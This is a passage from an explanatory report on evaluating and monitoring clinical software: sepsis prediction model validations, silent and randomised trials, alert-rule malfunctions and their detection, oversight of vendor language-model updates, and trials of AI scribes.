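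| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Based on Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| CDC's surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model's AUC was highest under the Medicare-based definition, but its positive predictive value was lower than under Sepsis-3 because the Medicare-based definition counted fewer than half as many cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures.

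Clinical criteria also depend on what clinicians do. Validation studies that use Sepsis-3 usually count an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, so they do not count a patient whom nobody tested or treated as a case. An early warning would have been most useful for that patient.

### How clinicians' suspicion leaks into a score

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The model counts antibiotics as a sign of risk, so its score crosses the alert threshold at 2:15. At 5 pm, new blood results complete the criteria for sepsis. A validation that compares the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met will show almost three hours' warning, although the doctor ordered the antibiotics before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage.

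Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They repeated the test of Epic's first model with progressively earlier cut-offs:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
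| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these signs appeared before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When tested only on scores from before the first of these signs, the model did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was 5%, so a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

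Charts also contain less information early in a stay, so leakage doesn't explain the whole decline. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and relied mainly on vital signs, nursing scores and patient history. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Part of the decline was therefore probably due to the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the steeper fall in Epic's model is consistent with its use of clinicians' decisions as inputs. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data may unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicion.

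### Why results differed between hospitals

A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, possibly because very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results without having sepsis. More sepsis would raise the model's positive predictive value if the model stayed equally accurate, but it was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis.

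Nine hospitals are too few to establish which of these factors mattered most, but the variation is well documented. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests covering 922,754 encounters or patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed almost all the variation to real differences between sites rather than chance. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that Epic's or Michigan's figures would apply to its own patients.

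### Tests of the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested locally retrained copies of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

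| Health system | Prevalence of sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUC remained between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new version seems to depend much less on leakage. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been correct.

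Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and excluded patients who met sepsis criteria during that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity there to about 42%, although doctors may need less help with patients who arrive with obvious sepsis.

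The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, but the old model's alerts had already been running, so the baseline could have included the same effect.

Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by hiding the scores. At a threshold of nine, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21% of all encounters. Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before treatment, but their results are less clear, since cutting off the scores at the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

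The headline AUC also depended on which patients were in the sample. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how its predictions are counted. They ran the standard version of a sepsis model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without retraining it locally. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

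The first method favours the model. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. For patients with sepsis, it also ignored false alarms from more than eight hours before sepsis began. The hourly method is closer to what clinicians experience, but its results depend on the length of the window.

Muting repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC further, to 0.53. Hospitals that mute repeat alerts to reduce fatigue risk silencing a correct warning that follows a false alarm.

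### The MetroHealth trial

An accurate score helps a patient only if it changes care, and faster treatment may not improve the outcome. Suppose that clinicians in Michigan had acted on half of the alerts for the 183 patients who hadn't received prompt antibiotics, and that this saved one life for every 25 patients treated sooner. The alerts would then have saved fewer than four lives across almost 7,000 flagged hospitalisations.

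MetroHealth tested the later steps directly with Epic's first model. Its team ran the score for nine months without showing it to clinicians, then limited it to the emergency department. At a threshold of five, the score flagged 89.5% of patients with suspected infection who later died or spent three days in intensive care. Its positive predictive value was 27%, and it reached the threshold before antibiotics were given in 53.6% of cases.

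Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised patients by the last digit of an internal ID number. For one group, the alert appeared on the department's tracking board and went to a pharmacist. For the other, the software only recorded the alert. The analysis covered 598 patients.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
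| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 of 285 (6.0%) | 31 of 313 (9.9%) |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in deaths could be. A trial would need about 750 patients per group to reliably detect a fall from 9.9% to 6.0%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for pilots.

Faster antibiotics probably can't explain such a large fall either. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with 4% higher mortality. By that estimate, saving 0.7 hours would reduce a death rate of 9.9% to about 9.6%. The rest of the difference may be due to chance, or the alert may have improved other parts of care.

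The trial shows that a mediocre score can be useful as part of a well-designed process. Doctors ordered antibiotics sooner after the alert, and patients received them sooner after the order, which suggests that the pharmacists also helped. Antibiotic use did not rise. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacists' help, and it took place in one emergency department whose staff had helped design the process. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which Epic's model did not speed up antibiotics.

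There are few other trials of sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one at a Thai hospital, where a different model raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. But Tarabichi warns that most of the evidence on such systems comes from before-and-after comparisons, and that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway.

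### What the TREWS study compared

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, has the most prominent claim to saving lives. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals over two years and flagged 6,877 sepsis cases before doctors started antibiotics.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis prediction system, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%. At one hospital, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ damage appeared, which probably reduced false alarms but gave doctors less warning.

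The 2022 outcome study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. Patients with prompt confirmation were less likely to die. Among patients the system also rated as high risk, the adjusted difference in mortality was 4.5 percentage points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

Both groups had TREWS, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones rather than care with and without the tool. This comparison could mislead. Suppose the alert has no effect, and two wards each have 1,000 patients with sepsis. The well-staffed ward confirms 80% of alerts promptly, and 10% of its patients die. The overstretched ward confirms 40% promptly, and 20% of its patients die. Across both wards, 13.3% of patients with prompt confirmation die (160 of 1,200), compared with 17.5% of the others (140 of 800), so the alert appears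 to cut mortality by 4.2 percentage points even though it has no effect.

The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but it is harder to tell from a chart how stretched a team was. Critics who had founded another sepsis-prediction company argued that such differences in care had severely biased the result. The TREWS team replied that this would require unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians behave. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets TREWS, so both sides had commercial interests. The study is good evidence that clinicians will use a more precise alert, but showing that the alert itself saves lives would require a randomised trial.

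### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital should run the version of the model it intends to use. It should finish any local retraining first and restart the trial if the vendor changes the model.

The trial should include the patients for whom staff would see the alert, and report each setting separately. If the hospital plans to use the score only on admitted patients, including thousands of healthy people who go home from the emergency department will raise the AUC above its value for admitted patients. The number of sepsis cases determines how long the trial must last. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 cases, or about 12,300 encounters at a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis. The Brigham usually tests new alerts silently for a few weeks. That may be long enough to count alerts, but not to count missed cases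 at most hospitals.

**Time of prediction.** The software should store each score when it produces it. Scores recalculated later can include information that staff had not entered at the time of the original prediction, such as a 2 pm temperature that a nurse charted at 4 pm. Analysts should then repeat the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate.

Evaluators can choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it on a later part, because a threshold usually looks best on the patients used to select it. Their report should give the number of flags per shift as well as percentages, both calculated after applying any muting rule that the live alert would have.

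An overall figure can hide large differences between subgroups. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It also wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients without sepsis. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the model's true sensitivity there could plausibly be from about 22% to 48%.

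**Comparison with current care.** For each correctly flagged patient, reviewers should record whether treatment had already begun. They should also calculate any existing screening score for the same patients. Tarabichi's team compared Epic's model with older scores using figures from a different study. This was quick but could not show whether the model or the older scores would work better at MetroHealth. Reviewers should also read some charts of flagged patients with no recorded sepsis, in case clinicians missed it.

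Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should write down what would justify going further. For example, a committee might require that an emergency department score raise no more than 12 flags a day, that at least 15% of them be correct, and that at least 40% of the correct flags come before any treatment. The score stays off if it fails. If it passes, the hospital can move to a randomised pilot like MetroHealth's, because it can't learn how clinicians will respond to the scores while they are hidden.

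## Malfunction reports and the monitoring of live tools

A silent trial tests one version of a tool over one period. After launch, a drug code can change, an analyst can edit the wrong rule or a vendor can upgrade the software, and any of these can break a tool that passed its trial. A malfunction occurs when decision support doesn't behave as its designers or users expected. Much of the evidence on malfunctions comes from hospitals that searched their own alert logs for them.

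### Four faults at the Brigham

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the outpatient record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital had written for itself. They estimated the size of each fault by comparing how often the affected alert fired with a projection of how often it would normally have fired.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | How it came to light | Estimated effect |
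|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, in a demonstration | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 850 days | Graphs of every alert's history | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders across the whole system | Software upgrade | A few days | Users' complaints | 859,182 extra alerts |
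| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Failure of an outside drug classification service | 19 days | Users' complaints | 69,592 extra alerts |

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but can disturb the thyroid, so the software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test every year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert, while new patients had the new code and did not. Because the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect for the first 12 months. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. One of the researchers discovered the fault while showing the alert to colleagues, and staff fixed it the next day.

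The team then graphed the history of all 201 active alerts and noticed a long gap in the lead alert. An analyst had added two conditions to the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, but left the accepted values blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire. The analyst may have meant to edit a different rule. By the time the researchers looked, someone had removed the conditions. The change database, which staff filled in themselves, listed no edits to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

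The upgrade included a code cleanup that programmers did not expect to affect reminders. Afterwards, the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. In the fourth case, a database error after a server restart caused the classification service to stop identifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug such as aspirin that helps prevent clots). The alert then recommended an antiplatelet for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams involved took weeks to trace the fault to the outside service.

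Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen a malfunction at their organisation, and 18 reported malfunctions linked to upgrades of the record software. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, and people who had seen a malfunction had more reason to answer, so the survey can't provide a national rate. But nearly all the list's members worked with commercial record software, so these problems are probably not limited to software built in-house.

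### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

The two faults that silenced alerts each lasted more than two years, while the two that produced extra alerts ended within three weeks. A mammogram reminder for a baby boy is obviously wrong. A doctor would notice a missing thyroid reminder only if they knew that the rule existed, that the patient had taken amiodarone for a year and that nobody had ordered the test. Missing alerts are also spread across many clinicians, who may be glad of fewer interruptions.

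Users may not report a problem even when a tool stops working completely. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, describe a hospital that used an outside service to advise doctors on whether a scan was appropriate. A connection fault stopped the advice for four days, and the alert went from more than 1,000 firings a day to none. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only because automated monitoring detected the drop.

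Hospitals nevertheless rely heavily on users to report malfunctions. In the 2016 survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine who had found them through testing and six through performance reports.

### What goes wrong at other hospitals

The 2018 study collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites through interviews, an online form and searches of alert logs. The researchers classified each one by what caused it, how staff discovered it, when it began and how it affected the alert.

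| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst built the rule wrongly | 14 | Minimum age entered as 10 instead of 16 |
| Experts designed the rule wrongly | 11 | A rule for all heparins omitted one type |
| New code or term | 10 | A new brand of an epilepsy drug was missing from the rule |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import tool scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Move between test and live systems | 7 | An unfinished rule went live with a finished package |
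| Changed values | 6 | Weights switched from pounds to kilograms |
| Failed outside service | 4 | The scan adviser stopped responding |
| Other | 6 | Nobody switched on a flu alert because the person responsible was on leave |

In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had never worked properly, and in the other 31 it worked at first and broke later. Comparing an alert's current counts with its past counts would not reveal the first kind of malfunction, because the past counts are wrong too.

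Of the 68 faults, 33 made alerts fire when they should not have, 18 stopped alerts that should have fired, 14 displayed the wrong text or action, and three slowed the record down. Users reported 37 of the faults, but they rarely report missing alerts, so missing alerts are probably more common than these figures suggest.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a recurring design error, found in nine rules that mishandled the way patients take a drug. One hospital's software suggested treatment for smokers unless they were already taking a drug such as varenicline. When varenicline became available as a nasal spray for dry eyes, the software counted the spray as smoking treatment and stopped alerting for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.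 At several hospitals, eye drops for glaucoma similarly suppressed an alert recommending beta-blockers for heart patients.

Comments that doctors typed when overriding alerts exposed three of the nine faults, all false alarms. One doctor wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" in response to an alert that advised monitoring blood levels, which matters only when patients swallow the drug or have it injected. Most typed comments in the Riyadh hospitals were gibberish, but a few like this one make comments worth searching.

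A blanket rule about routes can cause the opposite fault, a missed alert. One organisation had set its duplicate-drug alert to ignore drugs given by different routes. This made sense for a shampoo and a tablet, but it silenced the alert when a patient on an oral blood thinner was prescribed an injected one. The researchers recommend searching for drug lists that mix whole-body and local forms, and automatically notifying analysts whenever an existing drug appears in a new form.

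### Screening hundreds of alerts

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) looked for faulty alerts in the Epic system at Oregon Health & Science University. One expert examined graphs of 226 alerts over five years and picked out 21 with odd patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had harmless explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine. Staff and users had not noticed any of the four malfunctions. One affected an alert about recording cancer patients' height, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. The alert had stopped because the department it was meant for was no longer in the system.

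At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one confirmed malfunction a year, or more if some of the unexplained cases were also faults. The team struggled to explain old anomalies partly because each edit to a rule overwrote the previous version.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a faster method that the Mayo Clinic applied to about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023. The team ranked alerts by how often hospital staff overrode them and looked for any whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. Of the eleven alerts that accounted for nearly half of all overrides, eight were stable in frequency and three had risen sharply. A panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff reviewed the worst alerts in a single session, and smaller groups then investigated one that the panel did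 not recognise.

This alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking, and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. The technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The alert had begun as a surveillance tool for infection control staff, but a later change had made it interrupt bedside nurses, who considered the task outside their role. The team recommended showing it silently to infection control staff only.

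Mayo's method suits a hospital that wants to reduce interruptions quickly, but it starts from overrides, so an alert that has stopped firing would not appear in the ranking. Detecting such an alert requires a list of every alert that should be active and the number of times each is expected to fire.

### How quickly a count reveals a fault

A control chart plots an alert's count over time and marks limits above and below the average, often three standard deviations away. If firings are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of its average. Such an alert averaging 100 firings a day has a standard deviation of about 10, so three-standard-deviation limits would be 70 and 130 firings a day.

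If the alert stops completely, the chart shows it on the first day. But suppose a new drug code silences it for 10% of patients, so that it averages 90 firings a day. The daily count will then fall below 70 on only one or two days in a hundred. Adding the days together works better. After n days, the expected total is 100n, its standard deviation is 10√n, and the average shortfall is 10n. The shortfall reaches three standard deviations when:

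10n = 3 × 10√n, so n = 9

After nine days, the hospital would expect 900 firings, with a lower limit of 810. The faulty alert would average 810 firings over the same period, so the fault has about an even chance of being detected by then, and the chance rises each day afterwards.

Malfunctions in rare alerts take much longer to detect. If an alert fires twice a week on average, the chance of seeing no firings in w weeks is e^(−2w), so two silent weeks would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Silence has to last 3.3 weeks before it is as unlikely as a count below a three-standard-deviation limit, which occurs by chance about 0.135% of the time. A 10% fall in the same alert's firing rate would take more than eight years to reach that limit.

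These calculations depend on alerts being independent, which they often are not. At the Brigham, the same alert could fire several times during one visit. If every affected patient sets off an alert four times, the standard deviation of the daily count doubles to 20, and the nine days become 36. Counting each patient once a day removes most of this problem. Weekends also need their own baseline, because far fewer alerts fire then.

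Kassakian and colleagues could use control charts for only 154 of their 226 alerts, because the others lacked a stable enough history. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd patterns the expert had seen in those 154 alerts, but also flagged 44 alerts the expert considered normal. The pattern they missed was in a urinary catheter alert that fired fewer than ten times a day.

Monitoring more alerts produces more false alarms. A hospital that checks 1,500 alerts daily against three-standard-deviation limits would expect about four false alarms a day. It would do better to apply these limits only to the alerts whose failure would be most dangerous, and to wait for a longer run of unusual counts before flagging the rest.

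### Test cases for rare alerts

A hospital can check a rare alert without waiting for a real patient to trigger it. Staff create a fictional patient who should set off the alert and another who should not, and the software tests the alert on both every night. A complete failure then shows up the next morning instead of after three weeks. Unlike a control chart, these tests also catch a rule that has never worked.

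The test has to follow the same steps as real care. A fictional patient who had been on amiodarone since 2008 would have kept the old drug code and triggered the Brigham's alert throughout the fault. The test would have caught the fault only if it placed a new, backdated order from the current drug menu each time. The lead alert would have been easier to test, because any two-year-old without a lead test would have exposed its fault on the first night.

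The test should also run in the live system, since settings there can differ from those in the test copy. Some organisations in the 2018 study prohibited this, which made it hard for them to confirm that their alerts worked after launch.

### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Alert volume can also change without any fault in the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked the volume of alerts from Epic's sepsis model between November 2019 and April 2020. The hospitals belonged to four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The researchers used an alert threshold of six at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

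| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer healthy patients, but that alone cannot explain the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to only about 14%. The remaining patients must also have had higher scores, as would be expected if many were severely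 ill with COVID-19.

One week after the first case, there were slightly fewer alerts than before, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen. A chart of alert counts alone would not have shown this early rise. Kassakian and colleagues had assumed that the number of eligible patients varied by less than 20%, which is reasonable in normal times but was not true here. Hospitals should therefore track alerts per patient as well as total alerts.

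The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The pause coincided with the rise in alerts, which is consistent with the nurses' complaints. But the study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so it can't show whether the pause spared nurses useless work or deprived some patients of a timely warning. The model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan even before the pandemic, which makes it less likely that many patients lost a timely warning because of the pause. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

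Nurses noticed this change because it gave them more work. If the pandemic had lowered patients' scores instead, the nurses would have had much less reason to complain.

### When a vendor changes a language model

The behaviour of a tool that drafts notes or summaries depends on the language model, the prompt (the instructions that accompany each request) and the data feed that supplies the patient's chart. A vendor can change any of them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model. Release notes, when suppliers publish them, rarely disclose what has got worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

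A model can change greatly while keeping the same name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites the fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Recent updates can bring much smaller changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging search results and measured regression, the loss of judgements that the older version had got right. The rate was only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but with a different prompt the rates were much higher for nearly every family of models. A hospital therefore has to test the update with the prompt its own tool uses, rather than rely on a supplier's general test results.

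**Fixed test sets.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and testing against it whenever the model, prompt, retrieval method or underlying documents change. The wording of a summary may vary, so the test should check facts, such as whether the summary includes the patient's penicillin allergy.

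Institutions also need to compare results case by case. Suppose a hospital tests its summary tool on 200 fictional charts, and the old version omits an allergy from 10 summaries while the new one omits an allergy from eight. The new version does better overall, but it may have corrected seven summaries and introduced errors into five that used to be right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases, and that no single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would break. Since some updates arrive unannounced, the hospital should run part of the test set every day.

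Duke University Health System similarly tests its own tool, Scout, which answers questions about a patient's chart and cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing in May 2026 exposed a rare fault in which part of the search failed and Scout could answer without supporting evidence. Developers moved the evidence check to just before the answer and added two tests that run before every deployment.

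A month earlier, clinicians evaluating Scout's discharge summaries had found that it sometimes misread written dose instructions and added up doses incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such instructions could spot the errors. Duke instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first for that task and later for all users. Duke could do this because it controls Scout's instructions. A hospital with the same problem in a vendor's tool might have to wait for the vendor to fix it or switch the tool off.

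**Sampled review.** A fixed test set can't reveal that the live data feed has stopped including some records, such as notes from another hospital. To catch this kind of failure, reviewers need to compare a random sample of real drafts with the patients' charts. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) similarly distinguishes vendors' updates from local changes, which may need different kinds of monitoring.

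Sampling is slow to detect changes when errors are rare. By the formula used earlier for trials, detecting a rise in serious errors from 3% to 6% takes about 750 drafts from before the change and 750 from after it. A team that reads 50 a week would need 15 weeks for each set. Kellogg and colleagues suggest pooling results from tools that use the same model for similar work. In their hypothetical example, discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each omit information too rarely to raise concern, but the combined results show that the model fails when the input is too long. Pooling can also make a fault that affects only one tool harder to detect, so the separate results still matter.

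They also propose that a second language model screen drafts and send suspicious ones to people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) stresses that these automated judges also need version tracking and repeated validation. If the judge and the drafting model both change in the same week, a fall in scores could come from either. Rerunning the judge on drafts that people have already graded can show whether it has changed. People should also read some of the drafts it approves to find the problems it misses.

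**Version notices.** The hospital should ask the vendor to announce each change to the model, prompt or data feed before it takes effect. It should also store the version with every output, if the vendor discloses it. Duke logs each use of a saved Scout task with its response and citations, so staff can reassess the task after a model change and find users whom a defect may have affected. The Brigham had to restore backup tapes because it had no such log.

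**Outcome checks.** Some errors appear only after a clinician has accepted the draft. A hospital could count how often pharmacists correct medication lists after discharge, or how often an abnormal scan mentioned in the chart gets no follow-up. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track drift and hospitals check that the tool is safe in daily work, and says complaints alone are unlikely to be enough. The Brigham's silent faults support that view, since an omission from a summary is as hard to notice as a missing alert.

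Few organisations seem ready to do all this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that checking outcomes such as deaths and readmissions takes a lot of time and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. A hospital with little capacity could start with the fixed test set, which it can largely automate, and reserve human review for the tools that could do the most harm.

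The hospital also needs to plan how it will respond to problems that monitoring finds. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends setting one threshold that triggers an investigation and another that suspends the tool, and having a rollback plan for every update. Returning to an older model can itself cause errors. In the study of search judgements, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of previously correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of those that the newer version had got right. The hospital should therefore run its test set on the old version before restoring it. If it switches the tool off, staff will have to do the work themselves, and Kellogg and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI so that staff keep the skills to do it.

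## Studies of language-model tools inside the record

Language models inside the record now mainly draft notes of visits, draft replies to patients' messages, and comment on clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans. Researchers have tested note-drafting and clinical advice in randomised trials, but the evidence on message replies comes mostly from pilots and simulations.

### How much time AI scribes save

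An AI scribe records a visit and turns the conversation into a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Its registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah, lists GPT-4 as an example of the language models behind Nabla.

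Physicians in the Nabla group cut their writing time by 41 seconds per note, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group's time also fell by 18 seconds, so the scribe probably saved about 23 seconds per note. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, that is less than eight minutes a day. DAX Copilot made no significant difference to writing time.

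Low use explains part of this. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX Copilot in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds in each. But doctors probably picked the visits that suited it best, so more frequent use might save less per note.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a larger saving among keener users at UW Health in Wisconsin. Starting in October 2024, 66 clinicians got a scribe made by Abridge in three waves, six weeks apart and in random order. All had agreed to use it, and they used it for a median of 71% of their notes.

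Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) summarises the Wisconsin savings as 30 minutes of after-hours work and 21 minutes of note-writing. The after-hours figure depends heavily on some extreme values created by converting the usage data to a standard eight-hour workday. When Afshar and Baumann left out the highest 3% of observations, the after-hours saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The note-writing saving was still about 20 minutes per workday.

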